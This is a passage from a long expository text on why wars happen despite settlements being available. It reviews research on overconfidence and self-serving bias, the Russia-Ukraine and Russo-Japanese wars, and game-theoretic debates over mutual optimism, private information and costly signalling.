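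The choice of questions could exaggerate this result. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued in 1991 that people look overconfident in such tests partly because researchers pick questions with surprising answers. In their experiments, overconfidence disappeared when they drew the questions at random. However, Friedman also collected about 2,500 forecasts on questions whose answers nobody knew when he wrote them, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials were even more overconfident on these questions.

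The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement in the survey was true. Friedman tested this by asking half of a group for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110% on average and exceeded 100% for 244 of them. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, and suggests that it's easier to imagine how something might be true than how it might be false.

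The same bias could produce mutual optimism in war. A's officials are likely to ask whether A will win, and B's whether B will win. If their estimates add up to 1.10, and fighting costs each side 0.1, this bias alone removes half of the settlement range. The officials in the study had no stake in which group had killed more people, so in a war, a wish to win could add to the bias. Friedman recommends spreading probability over several possible outcomes instead of asking about one. For a war, this would mean estimating the chances of victory, defeat and a draw together.

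Officials also did better after a brief warning. Friedman randomly chose some to read about earlier participants' overconfidence before they began, which took two minutes on average. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), and 91% of the improvement came from being less certain. Both groups still scored worse than someone who always said 50%. Each official took only one survey, so the study could not measure how long the improvement lasted.

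Small corrections of this kind could matter in a crisis. If two governments each give themselves a 90% chance of winning, their estimates add up to 1.80. If both lowered their estimates to the 58% in Friedman's data, the total would fall to 1.16, and a settlement would be possible if the combined costs of fighting were 0.2.

The forecasts intelligence analysts make at work are less consistently overconfident. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found them underconfident. When the analysts said an event was likely, it happened more often than their estimates implied. Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates and found that the judgements were overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by US analysts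 and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

Friedman accepts that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. Analysts have more time, and colleagues who check their work. But leaders don't always use careful analysis. Friedman's example is the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, when senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed the army could easily stabilise the country. His survey is probably a better guide to decisions made that way, while the Canadian forecasts are probably a better guide to what a government could know if it listened to its analysts.

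### Wargames and the evolution of overconfidence

Friedman's officials mostly judged facts and events, not their own abilities. *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson and his colleagues, examined what people expect of themselves. About 200 people each played the leader of an imaginary country in a dispute over diamonds. Before the game, they predicted how they would rank among all the players. On average they expected to finish well above the middle, a clear case of overplacement, since the average rank of the whole group has to be in the middle.

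Players who expected to do better were more likely to attack, and those with the highest expectations tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Expectations rose with testosterone across the whole sample but not among men or women separately, so testosterone may not explain the difference between the sexes.

The experiment links overconfidence to aggression but doesn't prove that one causes the other. Players who already planned to attack might have predicted a high rank because they thought attacking was a good strategy. Losing a game is also far less serious than losing a war, and people may be more careful when their decisions could get them killed.

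Johnson and the political scientist James Fowler offered an explanation in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011) for why overconfidence survives, even though losing fights and resources to rivals with better judgement ought to eliminate it over time. In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each claims the resource only if it believes it is stronger, but neither can judge the other's strength exactly.

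Suppose a resource is worth 10 and two contestants each lose 2 if they fight over it. One has a 0.4 chance of winning a fight, and its rival backs down half the time. Claiming the resource is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 10 − 2), or 6, on average, while staying out is worth nothing. A contestant that correctly believes it is weaker stays out, while an overconfident one claims the resource and does better on average. If each contestant lost 15 by fighting, claiming would lose 0.5 on average. This fits Johnson and Fowler's finding that overconfidence spreads only when the resource is valuable enough compared with what contestants lose by competing for it.

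The advantage of overconfidence depends on the rule contestants follow. An accurate contestant would also claim the resource if its rule were to do so whenever it expected a net gain, rather than only when it judged itself stronger. The model also leaves out bargaining. Two evenly matched contestants in this example would each expect 3 from a fight, but could get 5 each by sharing the resource. Overconfidence may help an individual win things a rival would have given up anyway, and still leave both worse off when they could have settled.

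According to Discover's *Overestimating Your Own Abilities May Be an Evolutionary Boost*, Johnson and Fowler themselves limit the benefit of overconfidence to small-scale contests. They compare it to a craving for calories, which helped early humans but can harm people today. *Fortune Favours the Bold* extends the argument to states and reports that overconfident states had advantages in a computer simulation of war. It adds that individual biases appear to be stronger in groups and states. Friedman finds the evidence on groups more mixed. Discussion can correct an error when members hold different views, but can make it worse when they already agree.

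### Self-serving predictions in bargaining

Experiments on lawsuits show whether overconfidence stops people from reaching a deal, which neither the survey nor the wargame does. Researchers can give both sides the same facts and record what each expects from a trial. In one design, one person plays a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and another plays the driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knows the other has read them. They then predict how much a judge who saw the same file awarded. In the experiments that Babcock and Loewenstein review, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'. Private information can't explain this difference, since neither side had any.

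The researchers tested whether the bias caused impasse by changing when people learned which side they were on. In the 1995 experiment, 72% of pairs settled when they knew their roles before reading the file, and 94% when they found out afterwards. Knowing their role first evidently affected how they interpreted the file. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller.

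Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias after people had read the file. They gave the case to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Of the pairs who made no list, 65% settled within the 30 minutes allowed, and their predictions of the award differed by about $21,800 on average. Of the pairs who made one, 96% settled, and their predictions differed by about $4,700.

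The predictions of pairs who settled differed by an average of $6,562, compared with $41,800 for pairs who did not settle. Each negotiator paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. At the start, a pair could save at least $50,000 between them by settling, so a gap of $41,800 still left a settlement range. As they paid fees, the amount they could still save fell by $10,000 every five minutes. Within 15 minutes it was smaller than the gap, and no settlement could satisfy both negotiators, given their predictions.

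Telling negotiators about the bias didn't help. According to Babcock and colleagues, those who learned of it expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves. Friedman's two-minute warning did help, but it addressed a different error, overprecision, which officials could reduce by moving every estimate closer to 50%. A plaintiff who has ignored the defendant's best arguments, however, has to consider them to see what is wrong with their prediction.

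How a dispute ends also affects how much harm the bias does. Andreoni and Madoff (2007), in *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement*, compared courts that give everything to one side with courts that can divide the disputed money. In their example, each side thinks the judge is 60% likely to favour its case. If the winner takes everything, the plaintiff expects to win 0.60 of the prize and the defendant expects to lose only 0.40, a gap of 0.20. If the award depends on the strength of the plaintiff's case, the same biases lead to expectations of 0.55 and 0.45. This halves the gap to 0.10, so lower court costs are enough to make a settlement possible.

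They tested this with 40 pairs of students playing a brother and sister who disputed $400,000 of their mother's estate. When the winner would take all, 25% of pairs settled, compared with 50% when the judge could divide the money. With 20 pairs in each group, the difference could partly be chance. Going to court cost each side $10,000, so even a moderate gap in their expectations could rule out a settlement, which may be why so few pairs settled under either rule. The model implies that overconfidence should do more harm in war when each side expects the fighting to end in total victory or total defeat than when both expect it to end in a division of the territory.

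Negotiators with more experience than these students may be less biased, but Babcock and colleagues point to evidence that trial lawyers and union negotiators can be biased too. Going to court repeatedly may not correct the bias, because people who lose can blame the judge. Leaders who lose a war can similarly blame bad weather, a poor general or an ally.

### Russia and Ukraine in 2022

Russia had many precedents to judge by when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It had defeated Georgia in five days in 2008 and taken Crimea in 2014 with almost no fighting. But in 1994 its defence minister had boasted that a single airborne regiment could take Grozny, the Chechen capital, in two hours, and the first assault, which began at the end of that year, failed badly. Russian forces had also fought Ukraine's in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine, so each army had direct evidence of how the other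 performed.

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a November 2022 study from the Royal United Services Institute in London, concludes that Russia planned to complete the invasion in ten days, then occupy Ukraine and annex it by August. The study, which a Ukrainian general co-authored, identifies the lack of a fallback as the plan's greatest deficiency. Russian forces withdrew from around Kyiv by early April.

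The record of past wars made Russia the favourite but did not justify such certainty. Russia had more than three times Ukraine's population and over four times as many active military personnel. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, Russia's advantage was roughly 7 to 1, even after halving its figure. A forecaster using the same success rates that made Russia the favourite in 1904 would have planned for about a one-in-four chance of failure. The force Russia assembled, which US officials put at up to 190,000, was also no larger than Ukraine's active military.

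Many outside analysts made a similar mistake. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. In *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024), Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien found that specialists writing before the invasion had paid close attention to Russia's new weapons and military reforms but much less to Ukraine's armed forces, and so had overrated Russia and underrated Ukraine. Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told a Senate committee in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment.

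Analysts who rely on the same studies of Russian equipment can all become too certain of the same conclusion, and their agreement then adds little evidence that it is right. This may explain the American error, which self-serving bias explains poorly because the United States did not want Russia to win. Moscow had further reasons for error. Officials who told President Putin that Ukrainians would resist risked angering him, and his own writings had described Russians and Ukrainians as one people.

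Moscow misjudged who would win, and it also planned as if Ukraine would hardly fight. Some forecasts of a quick victory may still have been reasonable, even though Russia failed to take Kyiv. According to the Royal United Services Institute, Russia achieved a 12-to-1 advantage in forces north of the city, partly by deceiving Ukraine about where the main attack would come. With better luck in the first few days, it might have succeeded. Retrospective studies can also make warning signs look clearer than they were.

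Expecting little resistance also raised the minimum settlement Russia would accept. If Russia put its chance of victory at 0.95 and its costs at 0.02, it would have demanded at least 0.93 of what it thought was at stake. With a chance of 0.75 and costs of 0.20, it would have accepted 0.55. Ukraine might have refused even that, and Russian leaders may have attacked partly because they feared that Ukraine would become stronger with Western help. That fear could have led to war even if Russia had estimated its odds accurately, but Russia would then have had good reason to prepare for a long war.

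## Can two rational sides both expect to win?

Two governments may both expect to win because each overrates its own side. Many political scientists have thought that the same thing could happen without any error of judgement, because each government knows things about its own army that the other does not. The argument that this causes war has four steps:

1. Each side has private information about its own strength.
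2. When both have good news about themselves, their estimates of their own chances can exceed 1 in total by more than the combined costs of fighting.
3. Each side keeps its estimate when it sees that the other is also ready to fight.
4. No settlement then satisfies both, so they go to war.

The example of strong and weak sides from the discussion of calibration fits the first two steps. Two sides of the same type have even odds, and a strong side has a 0.8 chance of beating a weak one. A strong side that thinks its opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak therefore estimates its chance of winning at 0.65. When both sides are strong, their estimates add up to 1.30, and they can't settle if fighting costs each of them 0.1.

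The third step usually goes unstated. It requires a strong side to learn nothing from its opponent's willingness to fight, even though a weak opponent would have less reason to fight.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior, and their estimates of the probability of some event are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal. Two people have a common prior if they would hold the same beliefs given the same information. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

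Suppose two strong sides honestly tell each other their estimates. A says it has a 0.65 chance of winning. Only a strong A would estimate that, so B learns that A is strong, and A learns the same about B. Each then lowers its estimate of its own chance to 0.5, so they no longer disagree.

The proof considers all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. A's estimate of its chance of winning is the same in all of them, say 0.65, whatever A has learned privately. A's overall chance across these situations is an average of those estimates, so it is also 0.65. By the same reasoning, the overall chance equals B's estimate of A's chance of winning. Because the two sides have a common prior, they calculate the same overall chance, so their estimates are equal.

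Two sides can agree on an inaccurate estimate. Suppose A wins if both sides have bold plans or both have cautious ones, B wins otherwise, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each side knows only its own plan, so it puts A's chance of winning at 0.5. Neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate, although the two plans together determine who will win.

Governments rarely exchange honest estimates, so the theorem does not apply directly to most crises. But economists used similar reasoning to show that two people with a common prior cannot both knowingly expect to gain by trading a risky asset. If a well-informed owner is eager to sell, a buyer should wonder why. The buyer learns from the seller's behaviour, and governments can likewise observe each other's behaviour even when they can't trust each other's words.

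### Fey and Ramsay's challenge

The political scientists Fey and Ramsay applied this reasoning to war in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). They begin with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, whoever rolled the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a fee of less than 1/6. If either declines, neither pays anything.

A 4 would be worth playing if Bob played whatever he rolled. It beats three of the six numbers he could have and loses to two, for an average gain of 1/6 before the fee. But Bob would reason the same way and play only with a 4, 5 or 6. Alice's 4 can at best tie against those, so she should decline. Once both players decline with a 4, a 5 can at best tie, so they decline with that too. A 6 would then meet only another 6, and the players would pay the fee for a certain tie, so neither plays whatever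 they roll.

When each side is either strong or weak, the reasoning takes one step. Suppose the two sides can divide the disputed good evenly, and fighting still costs each of them 0.1. Based only on its own information, a strong side values war at 0.55 and a weak side values it at 0.25, so only a strong side would choose war over half the good. If war requires both sides to choose it, a strong side can infer that a willing opponent is also strong. It then lowers its estimated chance of winning from 0.65 to 0.5. War is now worth only 0.4 to each strong side, so both prefer the even split.

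Fey and Ramsay's theorem covers a whole class of such games. It assumes that:

- war is wasteful, since both sides always lose something by fighting, while a settlement divides the whole good;
- war occurs only if both sides stand firm, because either can choose a settlement whose terms do not depend on who chose it;
- war is a public event, so when the two sides are about to fight, their readiness to do so is common knowledge;
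- the sides have a common prior and draw every correct conclusion from their information.

Under these assumptions, war cannot occur in equilibrium, meaning when neither side could do better by changing its own strategy. The proof starts by supposing that it does, and considers all the situations in which the two sides fight. A must expect at least as much from war as from settling in each of them, so it must also do so on average across all of them. The same is true of B. If c_A and c_B are the average costs, p is A's average chance of winning and r is its average share from a settlement, then

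p − c_A ≥ r and (1 − p) − c_B ≥ 1 − r.

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 − c_A − c_B ≥ 1, which is impossible if fighting costs anything. The requirement that war be public allows the averaging, because each side then knows when it is in one of the situations that lead to war and can judge its chances across exactly those situations.

Fey and Ramsay prove that the result still holds under some kinds of poor reasoning, such as when leaders ignore bad news or fail to learn from the absence of a report. It can fail if a leader rules out what is true or gives too much weight to one hopeful possibility. In one of their examples, war occurs in three situations, with probabilities in the ratio 2 to 3 to 2, and country 1 would win only in the second. Its chance of winning a war is therefore 3/7, or about 0.43.

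In each of the losing situations, however, country 1 rules out the other losing situation but not the winning one, so it puts its chance of winning at 3/5, or 0.60. In the winning situation it would know that it was going to win, so a more careful leader would conclude from any doubt that the country was going to lose. Its opponent correctly estimates its own chance at 4/7, or 0.57. The estimates add up to at least 1.17, and the two can go to war if their combined costs are low enough. The theorem can also fail if the sides have no common prior.

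### The risk-return trade-off

Slantchev and Tarar replied that the argument for mutual optimism had left out how optimistic sides behave. In their view, optimism makes a side take a risk in bargaining that it would otherwise avoid, rather than leading directly to war.

They show this with the single-offer game from the discussion of the bargaining model, in which a refusal means war. A makes the offer, and B would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.4 if weak. War costs each side 0.1. A can offer 0.6 and keep 0.4 for certain. If A offers 0.3 instead, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.7, but a strong B refuses and A gets a war worth 0.2.

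Let q be the probability A assigns to B being strong. The low offer is worth 0.7(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.7 − 0.5q, to A on average. That is at least the 0.4 A gets from the safe offer whenever q is at most 0.6. Political scientists call this choice between a safe offer and a more profitable but dangerous one the risk-return trade-off. The threshold for q is the difference between B's two possible chances of winning, divided by that difference plus the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Here it is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. If fighting cost each side 0.2, the threshold would be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43, so A would take the risk less often.

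Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when q is below the threshold, and B optimistic when B is strong. Under these definitions, war occurs only when both are optimistic.

| A's belief | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B is strong is above 0.6 | A offers 0.6, B accepts | A offers 0.6, B accepts |
| Chance that B is strong is at most 0.6 | A offers 0.3, B accepts | A offers 0.3, B refuses and they fight |

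Fey and Ramsay had already objected to models of this kind. When B refuses the low offer, A learns that B is strong, and A would now rather give up 0.6 than fight. Just before the war, only B still expects to do well by fighting. They fight because the rules of the game don't let A make another offer. Fey and Ramsay argue that if the two governments had a hotline, one would call with a proposal that the other would accept.

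Slantchev and Tarar answer that a refusal may not tell A enough to end its optimism. Suppose B could have a 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 chance of winning, and A thinks all three equally likely. If war costs each side 0.1, A does best by offering 0.15, which only the weakest B accepts. After a refusal, the other two types are equally likely. If A could then make one last offer, it would offer 0.40 and run a 50% risk of war, because that gives it 0.375 on average, while the safe offer of 0.65 leaves it 0.35. After a second refusal, A would know that B was the strongest type. Slantchev and Tarar accept that some last refusal would always end A's optimism, but they say this doesn't explain how the sides could reach that point without risking war.

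Their other answer is a game with a hotline, in which A can respond to every refusal by continuing to negotiate, and war starts only if A lets a refusal stand. If A is satisfied with the existing division, it always keeps negotiating, and it has no reason to concede anything because B cannot fight without A's consent. The game is always peaceful, and B never gets more than it already has, even if it would do better by fighting.

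### Whether one side can impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar argue that the same problem lies behind Fey and Ramsay's theorem. Suppose two sides have even odds and know it, and a war would cost each of them 0.25 of the disputed good. War is then worth 0.25 to each. If a settlement gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, B prefers to fight. But under Fey and Ramsay's rules, A can choose the settlement and B has to take it. Neither side is optimistic or uncertain here, so the peace can't result from what they learn from each other. Slantchev and Tarar insist that in a sensible model of a crisis, any peace must be at least as good for each side as war.

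This criticism limits how far the theorem applies to real wars, but the inference behind the theorem is still persuasive. When two strong sides could divide the good evenly, neither has to impose terms on the other. Once each has revised its chance of winning to 0.5, both prefer half the good to a war worth 0.4. But the theorem also guarantees peace on terms that one side would reject if it could, and that guarantee is too strong.

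Slantchev and Tarar also doubt that a state can learn as much from an opponent's readiness to fight as a trader can from someone's willingness to trade. Someone who agrees to a bet reveals that they expect to win it, since they would gain nothing by pretending. In a crisis, a weak state may act ready to fight in order to frighten the other side into concessions. A strong state wants its opponent to know that it is strong, but the opponent can't easily tell it from a bluffer. The strong state can set itself apart only by doing something too dangerous for a weak one, such as raising the risk of war. Signals of this kind are another way in which two optimistic sides can end up fighting while both would prefer a deal.

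A show of readiness would leave each strong side's estimate at 0.65 if weak states always bluffed, but would reduce it to 0.5 if they never did, as Fey and Ramsay's reasoning implies. Most bluffers presumably give way before fighting begins, so a show of readiness should become better evidence of strength as war approaches, but by then both sides may be too committed to back down.

### Wars that either side can start

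Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, responded that their original setting was never meant to be realistic, but was a thought experiment in which mutual optimism ought to be both necessary and sufficient for war. They then turned to crises in which either side can start a war by itself. For these, they argued that war does not require both sides to be optimistic, and they no longer claimed that two optimistic sides would make peace.

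Suppose again that each side is either strong or weak, the split is even and war costs each side 0.1, but either side can now reject the split and attack. A strong B will attack whatever A does, so A's decision matters only when B is weak. A strong A has a 0.8 chance of beating a weak B, which makes war worth 0.7, so it attacks. A weak A would get only 0.4 from attacking a weak B, so it does not. War therefore occurs in three of the four combinations, including the two in which only one side is strong. Fey and Ramsay prove that in every game of this kind, if both sides are optimistic in some of the wars, there are other wars in which they are not both optimistic. They compare war to the light in an office shared by two students, either of whom can turn it on.

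Two sides can also stay at peace when both are optimistic. In one example, each country has a new weapon that works only in attack, a defence against it, or neither. A country with the defence would beat a country with the weapon 70% of the time, and has even odds against any other opponent. If the three types are equally likely, its average chance of winning is 0.57, so even with costs of 0.05, fighting seems better than keeping half the disputed good. But a country with the weapon attacks anyway, so the defended country's choice matters only against opponents it has no advantage over. It therefore stays at peace, and so does an opponent that also has the defence and has made the same 0.57 estimate.

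War can occur because countries expect it, even if none of them thought at the start that it would gain by fighting. In another example, two of the three types of country are equally good at fighting, and each has a 65% chance of beating the third. The two better types expect to win 55% of the time on average, and with costs of 0.1 they would rather keep half the good than fight an unknown opponent. All types can therefore live in peace. But if everyone expects the better types to attack, a country that has not yet been attacked can infer that its opponent is the weaker type. Attacking is then worth 0.55 after costs, so the better types attack, and war occurs in eight of the nine combinations.

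These examples all fix the settlement at an even split, which matters most when only one side is strong. If A is strong and B is weak, both put A's chance of winning at 0.65. If war costs each side 0.1, both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.55 and 0.75 to fighting. They fight in the model because B can't offer A more than half. Slantchev and Tarar could reasonably reply that an opponent who knows it is weaker will usually try to avoid war by offering the stronger side a larger share.

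Fey and Ramsay therefore also studied bargaining. They raised two objections to Slantchev and Tarar's use of the single-offer game. First, B knows the true odds, so it is hard to see how B could be optimistic about them. Second, A counts as optimistic exactly when it would make the low offer, so the finding that war requires both sides to be optimistic is true by definition.

The second objection is persuasive. Suppose mutual optimism instead means that no division satisfies both sides' estimates, as Fey and Ramsay propose for bargaining. In the game with chances of 0.7 and 0.4 and costs of 0.1, a strong B demands at least 0.6. A will concede that much only if it puts its own chance of winning at 0.5 or less, so there is mutual optimism in this sense only when q is below a third. When q is between a third and 0.6, A still makes the low offer and a strong B still fights, although both sides,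 by their own estimates, would have preferred a settlement. The trade-off explains these wars whether or not they count as mutual optimism.

Fey and Ramsay also show that if B is even a little uncertain about A's strength, a weak B will sometimes refuse A's offer and fight, so mutual optimism and war no longer coincide exactly. But the chance that a weak B fights falls towards zero as B's uncertainty does, so Slantchev and Tarar's account remains a good approximation when one side knows much more than the other.

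When both sides are equally uncertain, the trade-off still applies. In a version of the earlier example with strong and weak sides, A makes a final offer and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. Fey and Ramsay prove that a strong B refuses every offer it receives, even from a weak A. When a weak A meets a strong B, A gives itself a 0.35 chance of winning and B gives itself 0.65. These estimates add up to 1, so there is no mutual optimism. A weak A could satisfy a strong B by keeping no more than 0.25 for itself, but it does better by demanding just under 0.55, which a weak B accepts. If B is strong, the demand leads to a war worth 0.15 to A, but on average the demand is worth nearly 0.35. Fey and Ramsay's example of war without mutual optimism thus depends on the same gamble that Slantchev and Tarar use to explain how mutual optimism leads to war.

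### Strength and resolve

In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Alexandre Debs (2024) objects to the test that Fey and Ramsay apply, because other accepted causes of war, such as commitment problems, are not necessary and sufficient for it either. He counts something as a cause if it makes war more likely. He also argues that rational sides can remain optimistic after seeing that their opponent will fight, because some states fight out of determination and not because they expect to win.

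In the example of strong and weak sides, suppose that all the strong sides fight, and so do half of the weak ones, because they care so much about the disputed good. Two-thirds of the sides willing to fight are then strong. A strong side facing a willing opponent has a two-thirds chance of meeting a strong one, which it has a 0.5 chance of beating, and a one-third chance of meeting a weak one, which it has a 0.8 chance of beating. It therefore puts its own chance of winning at 0.6. A weak but determined side puts its own at 0.3.

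| The two sides in the war | Share of wars | Sum of their own chances |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 4/9 | 1.2 |
| One strong, one weak but determined | 4/9 | 0.9 |
| Both weak but determined | 1/9 | 0.6 |

Two strong sides can therefore both expect to win on the eve of war without any mistake in their reasoning. But across all the wars, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to exactly 1 on average. This must hold whenever the sides have a common prior and take each other's readiness to fight into account, because each war has one winner. So private information can make both sides optimistic in some wars only if, in others, both are pessimistic or one is pessimistic enough to outweigh the other's optimism.

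Fey and Ramsay's theorem still holds when motives are mixed, because it already allows each side to have private information about what fighting would cost it. If either side could impose a settlement, there would be no war. Debs reaches a different result because in his model, as in Slantchev and Tarar's, war follows when one side refuses an offer.

His 2024 model has two periods, with a good to divide in each. A, the stronger country, makes an offer. If B refuses, they fight, and the fighting may be decisive or end in a stalemate. A decisive victory gives the winner the good in both periods. After a stalemate, A makes another offer. Each country is uncertain about the other's military capabilities and about its resolve, meaning its willingness to endure the losses and expense of war. A decisive result is more likely when the countries' capabilities are more unequal.

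Debs finds an equilibrium in which the stronger country, A, begins with a demanding offer that the weaker country, B, accepts only if it has both low capabilities and low resolve. If B refuses, A hopes that B will collapse, because A would then never have to make concessions. If B survives, A makes a generous offer if its own resolve is low and keeps demanding more if its resolve is high. B may refuse the first offer because it hopes to survive and then find that A's resolve is low. This equilibrium requires that B's prospects depend more on its capabilities than on its resolve, and that A's depend more on its resolve.

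The two countries can thus be optimistic about different things. Suppose A gives itself a 0.7 chance of defeating B in the first round. B knows that its forces are better than A thinks, and puts its chance of survival at 0.7. If B believes there is a 0.6 chance that A will then offer good terms, it gives itself a 0.42 chance of success even without winning a battle. The two countries' estimates of their own success add up to 1.12, although both know that A is stronger.

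Debs applies this to the war between Japan and the United States. In 1940, the American economy was more than four times as large as Japan's. Before an imperial conference in September 1941, Japanese officials considered an American surrender almost impossible, but thought American opinion might turn against the war after Japanese victories or the defeat of Britain. President Roosevelt wanted to destroy Japan's ability to wage war so that it could not threaten the region again.

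This evidence shows that each government had a plan for success, but not that their estimated chances of winning added up to more than 1, because Japanese officials described a possibility and gave no odds. Other scholars think Japan attacked because it feared long-term decline under American economic pressure, which would make the war another example of a commitment problem.

### What the two camps still dispute

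Fey and Ramsay at first objected mainly that a rational side would not keep its estimate when it saw its opponent ready to fight. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), they instead emphasised that the possibility of optimism on one side is enough to create a risk of war. Slantchev and Tarar argue that incompatible estimates lead to fighting indirectly, through risky offers and costly signals. Debs agrees that a side should revise its estimate when its opponent is willing to fight, but argues that the revision is not always large enough to end the disagreement.

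All of them allow for war between rational sides with private information. They disagree about whether mutual optimism causes it, and much of that dispute depends on how they define optimism and what they count as a cause. A more practical question is whether a government can make a better offer after a refusal, and the answer probably varies from war to war. A state that hopes to gain from a surprise attack, as Japan did at Pearl Harbor, has good reason not to give its opponent a last chance to settle.

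The averages also suggest a test of how much private information can explain. If records showed that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning usually added up to well over 1 on the eve of war, even after each had considered why the other was willing to fight, private information alone could not explain them. At least one side must have reasoned badly, or the two must have started from different assumptions.

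## Hidden information, differing assumptions and learning by fighting

Two governments that disagree about their odds of winning a war could show each other their evidence. Fearon argues that both would gain, because a shared estimate would let them identify settlements they both prefer to war. So if hidden information causes war, something must keep the two sides from disclosing it. Alternatively, they may have nothing decisive to disclose, because they know much the same facts but reason from them differently.

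### Bluffs and signals

Suppose A is deciding how much of a disputed territory to seize, and B can first announce how much territory it would fight to keep. B faces no penalty for bluffing, so it will say whatever makes A seize least, whether or not it would fight. A knows this, so it seizes as much as it would have if B had said nothing. Fearon proves this for every equilibrium in which A does not pick its demand at random.

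German leaders treated Russian warnings as possible bluffs in July 1914. On 18 July Jagow, the German foreign secretary, told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing.

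The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also had reasons to hide his position. Looking like the aggressor might have cost him Social Democratic support at home and turned British opinion against Germany. He therefore concealed how far he had backed Austria, avoided asking directly what Britain would do in a war, and pretended to go along with a British proposal for mediation. This concealment made it harder to find out Britain's position. Fearon thinks it may be why the British foreign secretary saw no need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily.

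An opponent is more likely to believe a signal of strength if a weak state would be worse off sending it. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in another country, and making threats that would be politically embarrassing to abandon. Suppose B would win a war with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the good by fighting. Once A knows whether B is strong or weak, they settle in the middle of the settlement range, so a strong B gets 0.7 of the good and a weak B gets 0.4.

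A weak B would gain 0.3 by passing for strong, so a display that only costs money would have to cost at least 0.3 to deter a weak B from using it. But a strong B that paid this much would be left with 0.4, less than the 0.6 it could get by fighting, so no display of this kind is both believable and worth paying for.

A signal that risks war can work where one that is only expensive fails. Let r be the chance that mobilising starts a war. A weak B that mobilises gets 0.7 if there is no war and 0.3 if there is, so it expects 0.7 − 0.4r. This is less than the 0.4 it gets by staying quiet once r is above 0.75. A strong B gets 0.6 even if war comes, so at r = 0.75 it still expects 0.625 from mobilising, slightly more than it would get by attacking. A can therefore believe the signal, but only because mobilising brings a 75% chance of war. Fearon concludes that costly signals do not generally remove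 the danger of miscalculation and may increase the danger of war.

A state can also use war as a signal. Fearon suggests that Finland and the Chechens chose to fight much larger opponents partly to show that they were hard to subjugate. A state may also refuse to compromise in one dispute because it fears that others would then expect concessions too. In these cases, a government's decision to fight is weak evidence of its odds of winning that war.

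### Strengths that disclosure would ruin

Lindsey (2015) points out in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that most versions of Fearon's argument concern weak states that pretend to be strong. A state with a good plan of attack, by contrast, wants its opponent to know how dangerous it is, but the opponent could use any proof it gave to defend itself. Fearon thought this problem could help explain why states disagree about the odds of winning, although nobody had worked out the theory when he wrote.

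His example is the Russo-Japanese War. Japan's intelligence service had given its commanders a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in north-east Asia. They also knew what a decade of reform and training had done for their own army, which had little experience of war. Most European observers shared the Russian view that Japan was much weaker. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, were the main exception. The tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which would have drawn resources away from Europe, but they refused concessions because they believed Japan would not dare attack.

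The estimates that Fearon reports for the two sides add up to more than 1, but they are rough. The Japanese figure of fifty-fifty comes from one man, the chief of staff, at the council that decided on war on 4 February 1904. Estimates varied among Japan's leaders, and the navy asked for a two-week delay to improve its chances at sea. "Almost certainly" is Fearon's summary of what Russian leaders believed, and possibly none of them put a number on it. Still, any Russian estimate above 0.5 would take the total above 1.

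The two estimates may also refer to different wars. The chief of staff assumed that Japan would attack immediately, while the Russians did not expect an attack. Suppose he would have given Japan only a 0.35 chance, and Russia 0.65, in a war that Russia was prepared for. If the Russians put their own chance at 0.95 and had such a war in mind, the two sides disagreed about the same war by 0.30. The other 0.15 of the original 0.45 gap comes from the surprise attack that Japan was planning and Russia did not foresee.

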